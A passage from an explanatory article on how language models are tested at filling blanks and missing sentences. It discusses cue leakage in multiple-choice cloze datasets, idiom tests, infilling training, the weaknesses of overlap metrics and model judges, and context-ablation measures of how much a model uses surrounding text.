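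Schwartz and colleagues also trained a small language model on the stories and used it to pick the ending that was more probable after the first four sentences. It got 55% right. Dividing each ending's probability by its probability without the story raised accuracy to 67.7%, still below that of the program that was not given the story.

To repair the test, Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. One kept the original procedure but asked workers to match the two endings in length, topic and tone. The other gave workers the complete story and had them change its last sentence so that the story no longer made sense, without simply adding "not" or changing the length by more than three words. The second way left slightly fewer cues. Three people then checked every story with each ending, and the result was version 1.5 of the test.

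The table compares the two versions. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) supplies the scores of the system built on BERT.

| System | Original test | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, endings only | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best system of early 2018, with the story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| BERT system, endings only | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| BERT system, with the story | 90.1% | 81.9% |
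| People | 100% | 100% |

The best system of 2018 read the story, but on the new version it did worse than a classifier that saw only the endings. It had evidently relied on the same cues. Without the story, the BERT system kept about three quarters of its lead over chance on the original test and about three fifths on version 1.5, so the new version fixed only part of the problem.

The systems that read the story also didn't need much of it. Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, got a higher score when they gave their program only the last of the story's four sentences than when they gave it all four. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* likewise found that scores on both versions of the test fell sharply without the last sentence, while the middle sentences made little difference.

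A tester can easily find such cues by running the test with only the answer options. The program used for this check should be strong, because a weak one can miss cues. Sharma and colleagues scored 64.4% on the endings alone in their repaired test using simple word counts, and a year later BERT scored almost five points higher on the same endings.

### Whole sentences from a shared pool

Options are less likely to give the answer away if most of the wrong ones are correct for other blanks in the same passage. *SCDE* (Kong, Gangal and Hovy, 2020) does this with English exams for middle and high schools, in which teachers had removed about five sentences from a passage and added about two distractors of their own. A program that could spot the distractors would still have to read the passage to know where each remaining sentence goes.

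Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sentence Cloze Dataset for Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, built a similar test, *CMRC 2019*, from Chinese children's stories without any teachers. A program cut each story down to between 500 and 750 characters and removed pieces of 10 to 30 characters, splitting the text at commas as well as full stops. It always kept the first sentence, which usually introduces the topic. The false candidates came from the part of the same story that the program had cut off, so they are natural sentences about the story's characters and take almost no work to produce.

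| | *SCDE* | *CMRC 2019* |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 5,959 | 10,438 |
| Blanks | 29,731 | 108,180 |
| Blanks per passage | 5 | 10 |
| Candidates per passage | 7 | 13 |
| Chance, per blank | 14% | 7.5% |
| People, per blank | 87.1% | 95.3% |
| People, whole passage | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Best single model in the study, per blank | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Best single model in the study, whole passage | 29.9% | 23.0% |

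The passage and blank totals for *CMRC 2019* cover the whole dataset, but its other figures cover only the test set because the training passages have no false candidates. Both models in the table are variants of BERT that the researchers trained on the task.

People found the Chinese test easier per blank, even though it has twice as many blanks and more candidates. This doesn't support any conclusion about the two languages, because teachers wrote the English distractors to mislead pupils, while the Chinese ones are sentences from elsewhere in the fairy tale, which mislead only by chance. The readers were also different. Kong and colleagues hired online workers in the United States and Britain, while Cui and colleagues used university students.

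In one of the Chinese stories, a blue fox says it has a magic leaf and can turn into a bird. A blank follows, and then something flies to the top of a tree. In the correct sentence, the blue fox turns into a big blue bird. One false candidate is 小松鼠变成了一只蓝色的大鸟 ("the little squirrel turned into a big blue bird"). It's a good distractor because it changes only which animal transforms, but the sentence just before the blank is enough to rule it out.

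If mistakes in *SCDE* fell at random, a model that filled 71.7% of the blanks correctly would get all five blanks right in 0.717⁵, or 19%, of the passages. The model actually did so in 29.9%, because some passages are easier than others and because mistakes come in pairs. Passages in *CMRC 2019* have ten blanks, so passage scores for the two datasets cannot be compared directly.

Kong and colleagues also tested how much of the passage their best model needed, by training and testing it on different amounts of text around each blank:

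| Text the model saw | Per blank | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence before | 47.2% | 8.5% |
| The sentence after | 54.2% | 11.2% |
| Both neighbouring sentences | 66.5% | 25.2% |
| The whole passage | 71.7% | 29.9% |

They conclude that the task needs context from beyond the blank's immediate neighbourhood, but the table supports this only weakly. The two sentences next to the blank raise the model's score from 14% to 66.5%, which is about nine tenths of its lead over chance. The rest of the passage adds 5.2 points.

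One of Kong and colleagues' examples has the same feature. The passage gives advice to students going abroad, and the blank stands between "You won't go there as a tourist, but as a student" and "In addition, read about their laws". The right answer is to read up on the country's history and culture, and one distractor is to follow local trends so as not to look foreign. The next sentence is enough to choose between them, because "In addition, read" already suggests that the missing sentence was about reading, although Kong and colleagues say that the right choice only becomes clear from the entire passage.

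Their model may have understated the value of distant text. It could take in only 256 tokens at a time, while the average passage has about 320 words, and it judged the text before and after the blank separately, then averaged the results. A current chatbot reads the whole passage at once and could well gain more from distant sentences. No one tested people with the shortened passages, so it is unclear how many blanks a careful reader could fill from the neighbouring sentences.

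In one further experiment, the model filled the blanks from left to right, removing each sentence it used from the pool, and got 66.6% of them right. In another, it compared all possible ways of filling the passage, chose the best overall, and got 71.7%. The test is therefore harder when a model must commit to one blank at a time.

The teachers' distractors were effective at misleading the model. Without them, it filled 80.9% of the blanks correctly and completed 62.0% of the passages, twice as many as before. Part of that gain came from having fewer wrong options, since only five sentences remained for five blanks. But when Kong and colleagues replaced the distractors with random sentences from other passages, the model still completed 50.9% of the passages.

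They also trained a program to spot the distractors without seeing the passage, to check for the fault that spoiled the *Story Cloze Test*. Its F1 score, which combines the share of distractors it found with the share of its picks that were right, was 38%. Calling every candidate a distractor would score about 42%, so the program had found nothing useful.

### Idioms

Zheng, Huang and Sun (2019) made a far larger Chinese test, *ChID*, which removes only four-character idioms, known as 成语 (chengyu). It has about 581,000 passages from news, novels and essays, with 729,000 blanks. Each blank has its own list of seven options.

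A program chose the six wrong options using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Some of the wrong idioms had to be similar enough to the right one to tempt a reader, but not so similar that they would also be right. Five people therefore judged pairs of idioms at different levels of similarity. Among pairs that scored between 0.70 and 0.75, 12% were interchangeable. Between 0.65 and 0.70, almost none were, but more than half had similar meanings. Zheng and colleagues excluded every idiom that scored above 0.70, took the ten most similar that remained, and picked three of them at random. The other three wrong options came at random from the rest of the vocabulary.

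One passage describes a time when everyone ___ and hardly dared to show their faces, while one woman leaned on her balcony and watched soldiers march past. The options are:

- the right answer, 深居简出 (stay at home and seldom go out)
- the similar idioms 销声匿迹 (disappear from the scene), 离群索居 (live apart from other people) and 安分守己 (know one's place)
- the random idioms 一帆风顺 (go smoothly), 文不对题 (be off the topic) and 万里长征 (a long and arduous undertaking)

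Anyone who follows the passage can rule out the random idioms. Choosing among the other four requires knowing how Chinese writers use each one, which the passage does not show. "Disappear from the scene" is close to the right answer, and a learner of Chinese could understand every word of the passage and still pick it.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of the options by making two further versions of the test with the same passages. Three university students did a sample of each:

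| Wrong options | People | Best model of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated idioms | 97.6% | 82.0% |
| Three similar, three random | 87.1% | 72.4% |
| Six similar idioms | 82.2% | 66.2% |

The passages are no harder to follow in the last row than in the first, so people lost the 15 points because similar idioms are hard to tell apart. The version with unrelated idioms is easier, but it would better test whether a model uses the context.

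The models' scores also depended on idiom knowledge. Readers often cannot work out an idiom's meaning from its characters. 亡羊补牢 literally means mending the sheep pen after losing sheep, but people use it to say that it is never too late to put something right. On the same passages, the best model scored 72.4% with one embedding for each whole idiom and 63.8% with the average of the embeddings of the idiom's four characters. On a separate set of essays, which contain more rare idioms, the model's score fell to 62.9%, while people's stayed at 86.2%.

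A wrong answer in *ChID* can therefore mean that the model misread the passage or that it does not know the idiom. A tester could separate these causes by first asking the model to explain all seven idioms, then counting only the blanks where it explains them correctly.

### How close models are to solving these tests

In *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 that had no special training for the task on 625 *SCDE* passages. They counted a passage as correct only if every blank was right. They also made 169 new passages from the introductions of research papers, removing five sentences from each and adding two distractors from elsewhere in the same paper.

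| Model | *SCDE* passages | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 72% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% | 12% |

Three of the four models beat the 56.3% that people reached in 2020. Those people were online workers who spent about ten minutes on a passage, so their score is not the best that people can do. Still, a model that fills every blank correctly in 72% of the passages probably gets about nine blanks in ten right. The best models of 2026 are much stronger than these four, and *SCDE* is close to solved.

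The drop on research papers is harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues think that models find stories easier than expository prose, but *SCDE* contains expository prose too, including the advice about studying abroad. Another possible reason is that models remember the exams, which were on public websites before 2020. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of their data too. They also warn that scores may depend on the wording of the prompt, which could explain part of the large gap between Qwen2 and Llama, two models of about the same size.

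Models came close to human scores on *CMRC 2019* from the start. The winning entry in the contest that accompanied it, which combined several models, filled 90.8% of the blanks correctly, against 95.3% for people. It filled every blank correctly in 57.6% of the passages, against 75.0% for people. Models had reached 90% on the original *Story Cloze Test* by 2019, but a high score on that test is weak evidence of reading, and version 1.5 has the same fault to a lesser degree.

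Idioms stayed difficult for longer. *Chengyu-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models could tell whether an idiom is complimentary or not more than 95% of the time, and whether a writer had used one correctly about 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on both. But when they had to fill a blank in a long passage without options, their first choice was right only about 40% of the time. Fu and colleagues attributed most of the errors to misunderstood idioms. Some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable, since several idioms can fit the same blank and the answer key has only the one the writer used.

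## Tests in which the model writes the missing text

When a model writes the missing text itself, it can't get clues from a list of options, but the tester has to mark answers that nobody wrote down in advance.

### How the model gets the text after the blank

A chatbot can be tested by marking a gap in a text and asking it to fill the gap. In *What am I missing here?*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) replaced one sentence of a document with a marker and, after the document, instructed the model to write only the missing sentence.

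Earlier models could only continue a text, so researchers had to train them to fill gaps. Donahue, Lee and Liang (2020), in *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks*, did this by rearranging the training texts. They took short stories, abstracts of computer science papers and song lyrics, cut out pieces at random and put the pieces at the end. The sentence "She ate leftover pasta for lunch" became:

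> She ate ___ for ___. ‖ leftover pasta / lunch /

The double bar stands for a special symbol that marks the end of the article, and each slash for one that marks the end of an answer. After training, the model receives a new text up to the double bar and writes the missing pieces. It still predicts words one at a time from left to right, but the whole article now comes before the answers.

To see whether the later text helped, Donahue and colleagues trained versions of the same model, GPT-2, that saw different parts of the text, and had them predict a hidden sentence. They measured the result as perplexity. If the model gives the *n* tokens of the hidden sentence the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, then

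$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| What the model saw | Stories | Abstracts | Lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text before the blank | 18.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Only the text after the blank | 27.1 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Both | 15.6 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

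Seeing the text after the blank lowered the models' perplexity by 15 to 20%, so they did use it. The model in the middle row started from ordinary English and had to learn to write sentences backwards. This was a serious handicap, so its result does not show that later text is less useful than earlier text.

In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models from the start to fill in missing text. They cut half of the training documents at two random points and moved the middle part to the end. The models continued texts as well as models trained without this change, and they assigned the missing middle a higher probability when they were given the text after it.

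Even so, filling a gap was harder for the models than continuing a text, because they had to stop at the right moment. In one example, the narrator is at first a child who only likes video games, and the text after the blank says that this is how he got interested in AI research. In one attempt, the model writes about gaming for more than 13 hours a day and skipping classes before reaching the length limit mid-sentence. The attempt continues the opening well but doesn't explain how the narrator got from games to research.

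Models for writing code now commonly learn to fill gaps in this way (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *DreamOn*), but some models do not need the rearranged texts. A diffusion language model starts with a row of hidden tokens and uncovers them over several rounds in any order, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap from the beginning. *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (Guo and Ermon, 2025) describes a related kind of model that can also predict tokens in any order.

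Most diffusion models need to be given the length of the gap in advance. Wu and colleagues tested one on filling in single missing lines of code. When the gap had exactly the right length, 93.3% of its answers worked. When they instead fixed the gap at one of five lengths between 4 and 64 tokens, an average of 55.3% worked. After they trained the model to lengthen or shorten the gap as it wrote, the average rose to 90.8%.

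Giving a diffusion model a gap of exactly the right length is therefore a strong hint, much like telling the readers of *Chinese WPLC* how many characters the missing word has. Asking a chatbot for two sentences is a weaker hint.

### Three kinds of score

Bavarian and colleagues had their models fill gaps in code, because a completed program either passes its tests or fails them. One change to the training raised the share of working programs at every model size, but it increased the log-probability of the missing text by only about 0.001 per token. Measuring the probability a model assigns to the original text can therefore miss real differences in what it writes.

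Testers compare the model's text with the reference text, ask people which version they prefer, or have a model grade it, because they can't test a story by running it, as they can with code.

These scores can disagree badly. Suppose the missing text in Marta's story is the whole sentence "Marta sold the van and bought a bicycle", and two models fill the gap like this:

- **Fill A:** Marta sold the van and bought a lorry.
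- **Fill B:** These days she pedals the loaves across herself.

Fill A cannot be right, because the council has closed the bridge to motor traffic. Fill B explains why the bread is on time again and why Marta's knees hurt.

ROUGE-1 combines the fraction of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the answer. The reference and both fills have eight words each. Fill A shares seven words with the reference and scores 7/8, or 0.875. Fill B shares only "the" and scores 1/8, or 0.125.

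BLEU looks at sequences of one to four words, takes the share of the answer's sequences that occur in the reference for each length, and averages the four shares by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. For Fill A this gives

$$\left(\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{4}{5}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.84$$

Fill B shares no sequence of two or more words with the reference, so its score is 0.

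Embedding similarity is meant to be less strict about wording. A program such as SBERT compares embeddings of whole sentences instead of single words, so paraphrases can score well without sharing any words. It would probably still give Fill A the higher score, since a lorry and a bicycle are both vehicles and the rest of the sentence is identical.

| Score | Fill A (lorry) | Fill B (pedals) |
|---|---|---|
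| ROUGE-1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| BLEU | 0.84 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | probably high | probably lower |
| Reader who knows the whole story | rejects it | prefers it |
| Model judge, out of 5 | perhaps 3.0 | perhaps 4.8 |

Suppose the judge grades five qualities and averages them. The marks here are invented but realistic. Fill A gets a perfect 5 for fluency and 4 for informativeness. Even if the judge notices the closed bridge and gives 2 for each of the three qualities that concern the story, the average is 3.0. A fill that makes nonsense of the story can therefore get a middling mark, so testers who care about context use should report the marks for fit with the text separately.

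Donahue and colleagues rejected overlap metrics for this reason in 2020, and the problem is worse when a model has to write a whole paragraph, as in *MGAL* (2026).

Researchers who develop new kinds of models still use BLEU and ROUGE because they are quick to compute and easy to compare. *Set Diffusion* (2026) reports ROUGE for stories with one to three middle sentences missing, and *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) reports both metrics for gaps of two to eight tokens. In *PreDiff-LM* (2026), a diffusion model scores 14.8 out of 100 on BLEU when half of the text is missing, compared with 11.5 for the method of Donahue and colleagues. Neither model wrote much that resembled the original, and we cannot tell from the scores which one wrote better text.

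Human judgments can also fail to detect a model's use of context. Donahue and colleagues replaced one sentence of a five-sentence story with a model's sentence and asked people to identify it. People failed 45% of the time when the model was given the rest of the story, and 41% when it was given only the text before the gap. If a model's sentences were completely convincing, people would fail about 80% of the time, because a reader who guesses picks the right sentence one time in five. The later text had clearly improved perplexity, but it made only a four-point difference here, which could easily be chance with 100 responses for each model.

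### When a different sentence is just as good

Wyatt and colleagues evaluated the same fills with both overlap scores and human preference. They sampled 400 documents from each of three sources: the five-sentence stories behind the *Story Cloze Test*, cooking instructions, and Wikipedia. They removed a sentence at random and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fill the gap.

For the preference test, one of the researchers read 50 documents for each model and source. The researcher saw the original sentence and the model's in random order and could choose either or neither. The table shows the three models' average similarity scores and their combined preference counts, which total 150 per source.

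| Source | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | SBERT | No preference | Preferred the model's | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 100 | 23 | 27 |
| Recipes | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 91 | 17 | 42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 110 | 10 | 30 |

The generated sentences looked little like the originals, yet the reader had no preference in about two thirds of all cases. Sentences for Wikipedia articles were the least similar to the originals, and the reader most often had no preference between the two. Sentences for recipes were the most similar, but the reader chose the original most often. Wyatt and colleagues suggest that a recipe's fixed order of steps makes the missing one easier to guess and mistakes easier to see. In one recipe, the original sentence was "Serve and enjoy", and Gemini wrote "Keep it in the fridge".

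They conclude from the similarity scores that the models are "poor at predicting masked sentences in low-structured domains". The examples they print support this only weakly. In one story, a narrator runs around a pond, and a year later there is only dirt. The original ends with "I was surprised", but GPT-4o wrote that a long drought had dried up the pond. In another, the batteries in a cyclist's lights keep running out. The original continues with "I drove forty five minutes in the dark", but Gemini wrote that replacing the batteries was expensive and inconvenient. Even a careful reader could not have inferred the original sentence in either case, so the low scores mostly reflect blanks that could not be filled from the surrounding text.

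Wyatt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how close people would get to the original sentences. Without this human baseline, it is impossible to tell whether a BLEU score of 0.03 is bad.

The ties are also weaker evidence than they look. The test was blind, but its only reader was an author of the study. The differences between sources are small, given that they rest on one person's choices. A tie means only that the model's sentence read as well as the original, so it could still be wrong. If the missing sentence in a Wikipedia article contained a date, a made-up date would read just as smoothly, which may be one reason Wikipedia had the most ties.

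The similarity scores are more useful when they are very high, because that can be a sign that the model memorized the text. One story, with its first sentence removed, begins "He decides to snack on some peanuts", and the man feels much less hungry afterwards. Gemini supplied the original sentence word for word: "John is feeling a little hungry". A reader could infer the hunger, but the name John occurs nowhere else in the story. Gemini may have guessed a common name and matched the wording by chance, or it may have seen the story in training. In an early version of their paper, Wyatt and colleagues called the generally low scores surprising, because all three sources were probably in the models' training data. The low scores are reassuring because they mean that the models were mostly not reciting.

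### Whether the middle is easiest

Wyatt and colleagues also report that the models did best when the missing sentence was in the middle of a text, with context on both sides, but the detailed scores in the appendix contradict this. The result would have been good evidence that the models use context. The figures below are for the stories and come from BLEURT, a program that rates how close two sentences are in meaning.

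| Model | First sentence missing | Last sentence missing | Average over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.461 | 0.406 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.384 |

Claude and Gemini did better on the first sentence than on the average sentence. If the random blanks fell evenly on the five sentences, the average for the three middle ones follows from the table:

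$$\text{middle} = \frac{5 \times \text{average} - \text{first} - \text{last}}{3}$$

This gives about 0.408 for Claude and 0.366 for Gemini, both well below their scores for the first sentence. GPT-4o's figures for the first and last sentences are identical to four decimal places on all four similarity measures, so one row is probably a copying mistake and the figures can't be used to compare the two positions. The recipes show the same pattern as the stories. Two of the three models did better on the first sentence than on average by BLEURT, and all three did by SBERT.

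The appendix supports the claim that the last sentence is the hardest to restore. The lack of later text cannot fully explain this, because the first sentence has no earlier text and scored best for two models. The kind of sentence also matters. A story often opens by introducing a person and a situation that the rest depends on. In one story, a man installs his favourite apps, buys a case and shatters his phone within hours. The missing first sentence was "Josh was so excited about his new phone", and Claude wrote nearly the same thing. Last sentences are often comments, such as "I was surprised", that could have been different.

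Removing several sentences in a row steadily lowered similarity for recipes. It hardly changed similarity for Wikipedia, perhaps because the neighbouring sentences of an encyclopedia article had not helped the models much to begin with.

### Twenty models and a judge

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, September 2026) reports a larger test, with 9,142 items made by removing one to three consecutive sentences from four kinds of English text: the same collection of five-sentence stories, short narratives that people wrote to accompany photographs, news articles, and Wikipedia. The test covered 20 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier and well behind today's best.

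A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then graded each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- fluency
- faithfulness to the context, which means no contradictions or unsupported claims
- coherence with the text on both sides
- consistency with the story's characters, timeline and tone
- informativeness, which means filling the gap with something specific

C3EBench also relies on a model judge. Model judges are appealing because checking answers by hand is slow. Two people each checked a sample of 300 answers for Hossain and colleagues, taking eight minutes per answer, or about 40 hours per person. At that rate, one person would need about 80 years of full-time work to check all of the study's nearly 1.3 million answers.

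The judge agreed moderately with these two people, with Spearman correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 between its marks and theirs. The two people's agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65. Hossain and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the judge is nearly as reliable as a second person, but the figures come from different measures. Cohen's kappa counts matching marks beyond those expected by chance, while Spearman correlation only compares how the marks rank the answers. A judge that gave every answer one mark too many could still get a perfect Spearman correlation.

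The average over all models was 3.80 with a moderately detailed prompt. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters had the best score, 4.021, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion reached 4.018 with a different prompt. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion never got above 3.71. Hossain and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably predict quality. Still, it is odd that a 2-billion-parameter model beat one 35 times its size at a task that depends on reading. Small models may follow short stories as well as large ones, or the judge may reward something else, such as smooth and cautious sentences.

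Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the average score to 3.64. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the examples drawing attention away from the story. Another possible cause is that the examples don't match the task. They show how to fill "The quick brown ___ jumped over the lazy dog" with "fox", and the prompt includes an instruction to follow them, but the task is to write up to three sentences.

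### What the judge let through

Hossain and colleagues print six answers as examples of high quality. Three of them have faults that the judge should have caught.

One story reads "Erin loved to play football", then has a gap, and ends "He stopped playing football with them". In the original, Erin's friends tackled him too roughly. The model wrote that Erin suffered a serious injury and could not continue playing. The judge gave this answer 5 on every criterion, including coherence with both sides. But the answer never mentions the friends, so "them" refers to nobody. That word was a clue to the missing text, and neither the answer nor the mark reflected it.

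A second answer, about a tennis player who learns to restring his own racket, got 5 for fluency even though it breaks off after "he decided to learn how to".

The third is an entry about the town of Chester, Arkansas, with a missing sentence on the share of households that consist of one person. The original figure was 14.3%. The model wrote 28.6%, and the judge again gave it full marks. The original figure is not recoverable from the rest of the entry, like the captain's "1998", but a careful reader could have ruled out 28.6%. The entry gives the town 35 households and 26 families, which leaves nine households that are not families. The census does not count people who live alone as families, so there can be at most nine of them, while 28.6% of 35 is ten.

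The judge did not see the original sentences. Showing it the originals would help it catch wrong figures, but it might then give low scores to good answers that differ from them, as overlap metrics do. Checking each answer against a list of facts from the context that the answer must be consistent with would avoid both problems. The list for Erin would include someone for "them" to refer to, and the list for Chester would include the nine households.

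### Scores that disagree, and stories that are too short

The overlap and embedding scores in the study had almost no relation to the judged quality. Correlations between five such metrics and the five criteria ranged from 0.02 to 0.14, with the highest between shared character sequences and informativeness. The judge has faults of its own, so the low correlations don't prove that it is right, but a model that leads on ROUGE could easily be among the worst by the judge's marks. Testers should not use one kind of score as a substitute for the other.

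Hossain and colleagues found that most of the very poor answers, those with an average score below 2, came from stories of five or six sentences. They list the share of low scores for 20 combinations of story length, gap position and gap length. The share is between 10% and 16% for each of the six combinations with the shortest stories, and less than 2% for each of the others. They call these figures failure rates, but the 20 figures add up to about 98%, so they may instead be shares of all the failures. In that case the shortest stories, which make up 46% of the items, account for about 77% of the failures. They would still be harder than the longer ones, but by much less than a comparison of 16% with 2% suggests.

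Hossain and colleagues consider a lack of surrounding text to be the main cause of failure, but other results in their study make the length of the text look less important. Both story collections have five sentences per story. When the gap was in the middle of an ordinary story, the judge scored about two thirds of the answers above 4, averaged over the five prompts. That is about the same as for news articles with more than 30 sentences, and better than for Wikipedia. For the stories based on photographs, the share was under half. Those stories may be harder because their writers were describing pictures that the model cannot see.

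The position of the gap made little difference here. With the moderately detailed prompt, the average marks were 3.80 for gaps at the beginning, 3.82 in the middle and 3.78 at the end. This is more evidence that having context on both sides doesn't make the middle clearly easier to fill, at least when a judge marks the answers.

To see how much the grades depended on the judge, Hossain and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, regrade a tenth of the items for four models.

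| Model | Marks from GPT-4.1-mini | Marks from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 32B | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.28 | 4.22 |

The first two models answered one prompt, and the last two answered another that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both judges scored Gemma 0.22 higher than DeepSeek-Qwen. But the first judge scored Mistral Nemo 0.13 higher than OLMo, while the second scored OLMo 0.18 higher. Generating the answers again with the same judge changed a model's average by only a few hundredths, so the choice of judge adds more uncertainty than regenerating the answers. Most of the 20 models are within 0.2 of each other, so their order on the leaderboard is nearly meaningless.

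These tests do not directly measure whether a model uses the surrounding text. A high mark for coherence shows that an answer fits that text, but a generic answer can fit too. Hossain and colleagues told the judge to penalise generic filler, but they did not test the models on the same gaps with part of the story removed. It is therefore unknown whether the models would have scored 3.8 or 2.5 without the second half of the story.

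They checked for memorization by counting answers with a ROUGE score of at least 0.8 against the original, which means nearly the same words. They found 1,624 out of 1,279,880, or about 0.13%, and the highest rate for any single model was 0.30%. Verbatim recitation was rare, at least among these fairly small models. The check cannot detect a model that remembers what happened in a story and tells it in its own words. For example, it would flag "John is feeling a little hungry" but not "John wanted a snack", even though the name would be just as suspicious.

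## Checking that the answer came from the context

A judge can give the same score, say 4 out of 5, to a model that followed the story and to one that wrote a sentence vague enough to suit most stories. To tell them apart, the tester removes part of the article, has each model fill the same blank again, and sees how much worse the answer gets.

### Seven versions of one blank

The tester runs the full article first, because if the model cannot fill a blank with everything in view, removing text will reveal little. For Marta's bakery, the probability that a model gives to "bicycle" might change like this (the numbers are invented):

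| Version | What the model reads | Probability of "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole story | 0.30 |
| Text before only | Everything up to the blank | 0.12 |
| Text after only | Everything from the blank onwards | 0.03 |
| Nearest sentence only | "Marta sold the van and bought a ___" | 0.02 |
| Sentences shuffled | The whole story in a different order | 0.24 |
| Another article's context | Marta's sentence in the middle of the ferry report | 0.015 |
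| No context | Only the instruction to supply a word | 0.0001 |

Most of the evidence comes before the blank, where the council closes the bridge to motor traffic. The later mentions of the hill and the knees raise the probability from 0.12 to 0.30. A model that used only the text before the blank would score about the same in the first two rows.

The nearest text is the sentence containing the blank when a word is missing, or the sentences on either side when a whole sentence is missing. A model that does almost as well with only this text as with the full article did not need the rest. In *MGAL*, for instance, models that chose missing sentences tended to rely on shared words and simple connectors, which the neighbouring sentences can supply.

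Shuffling the sentences, as Chihara did for human readers, keeps every fact but changes the order. A model can still fill Marta's blank fairly well, because a closed bridge rules out engines wherever the sentence about it appears. A small drop in performance after shuffling therefore does not mean that the model failed to use the article.

Sentence order also seems to matter less the further back the text lies. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how well two models predicted 30 tokens from the middle of a document when up to 1,024 earlier tokens were intact, were scrambled or had their sentences reordered. Correct sentence order gave almost no benefit beyond 100 tokens, but the content of distant sentences kept helping. The main run used ten collections of text, none in Chinese. A shorter run found the same general pattern in other language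 families, including the one Chinese belongs to.

Barenholtz also removed earlier sentences one at a time. Removing a sentence from the nearest 32 tokens made the prediction worse about 90% of the time. Removing one from more than 500 tokens back did so 55–60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. A tester who deletes distant sentences at random will therefore often measure noise.

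One version uses another article's context because length alone can change a model's predictions. Barenholtz found that perplexity fell as the context grew, even when the text consisted of random tokens. When Marta's sentence is placed in the ferry report, it has about as much text around it as in the original story, but none of that text helps fill the blank.

The last version removes the whole article but keeps the answer options, if there are any. The same kind of check on the *Story Cloze Test* showed that models could often pick the correct ending without seeing the story.

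Which text the tester cuts also matters. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), Anthropic's Opus model answered questions whose supporting facts lay among large amounts of filler. On one of the tasks, it got 95–100% right with the full text. Its score fell to 30% when the researchers kept a quarter of the text without regard to where the facts were, but stayed at 95% when they cut only filler. A tester can make the same comparison by deleting the sentences with the underlined clues in one version and the same amount of clue-free text in another, and only the first deletion should lower the score.

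### Putting a number on the gain

If *x* is the right filling, the context gain is

$$\text{gain}(x) = \log_2 P(x \mid \text{full context}) - \log_2 P(x \mid \text{reduced context})$$

"Bicycle" has a probability of 0.30 with the full story and 0.02 with only the nearest sentence. The probability is 15 times as high with the full story, and log₂ 15 is about 3.9, so the gain is about 3.9 bits. Each bit is one doubling of the probability of the right answer. A gain of zero means the extra text made no difference, and a negative gain means it made the right answer less likely.

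The gain is the logarithm of the ratio that Ge and colleagues used to choose their Chinese blanks. Many researchers use natural logarithms and report the gain in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Ge and colleagues' preferred threshold, a ratio of *e*, is a gain of one nat.

Comparing the full text with different reduced versions measures different parts of the gain from context. *Learning from Context* (2026) gives an example where a word has a probability of 20% after the full text, 5% after only the last four tokens, and 10% after the text with its older words shuffled. Keeping the older words in their original order gains 2 bits over removing them and 1 bit over shuffling them.

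The tester should report the gain together with either the probability given the full context or the accuracy. A rise in probability from 0.0002 to 0.003 is also a gain of 3.9 bits, but a model that gives the right word a probability of 0.003 will almost never produce it.

The formula is of little use for a missing paragraph, because the original wording is only one of countless good ones. The tester can then use marks:

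$$\text{gain in marks} = \text{average mark with full context} - \text{average mark with reduced context}$$

The judge has to read the full article both times, even when the model saw only part of it. Otherwise "Marta sold the van and bought a lorry" would look like a good answer to a judge who did not know about the bridge. A scale of 1 to 5 limits the measured gain from context. If a vague sentence scores 3.5 without any context, reading the whole article can add at most 1.5 points.

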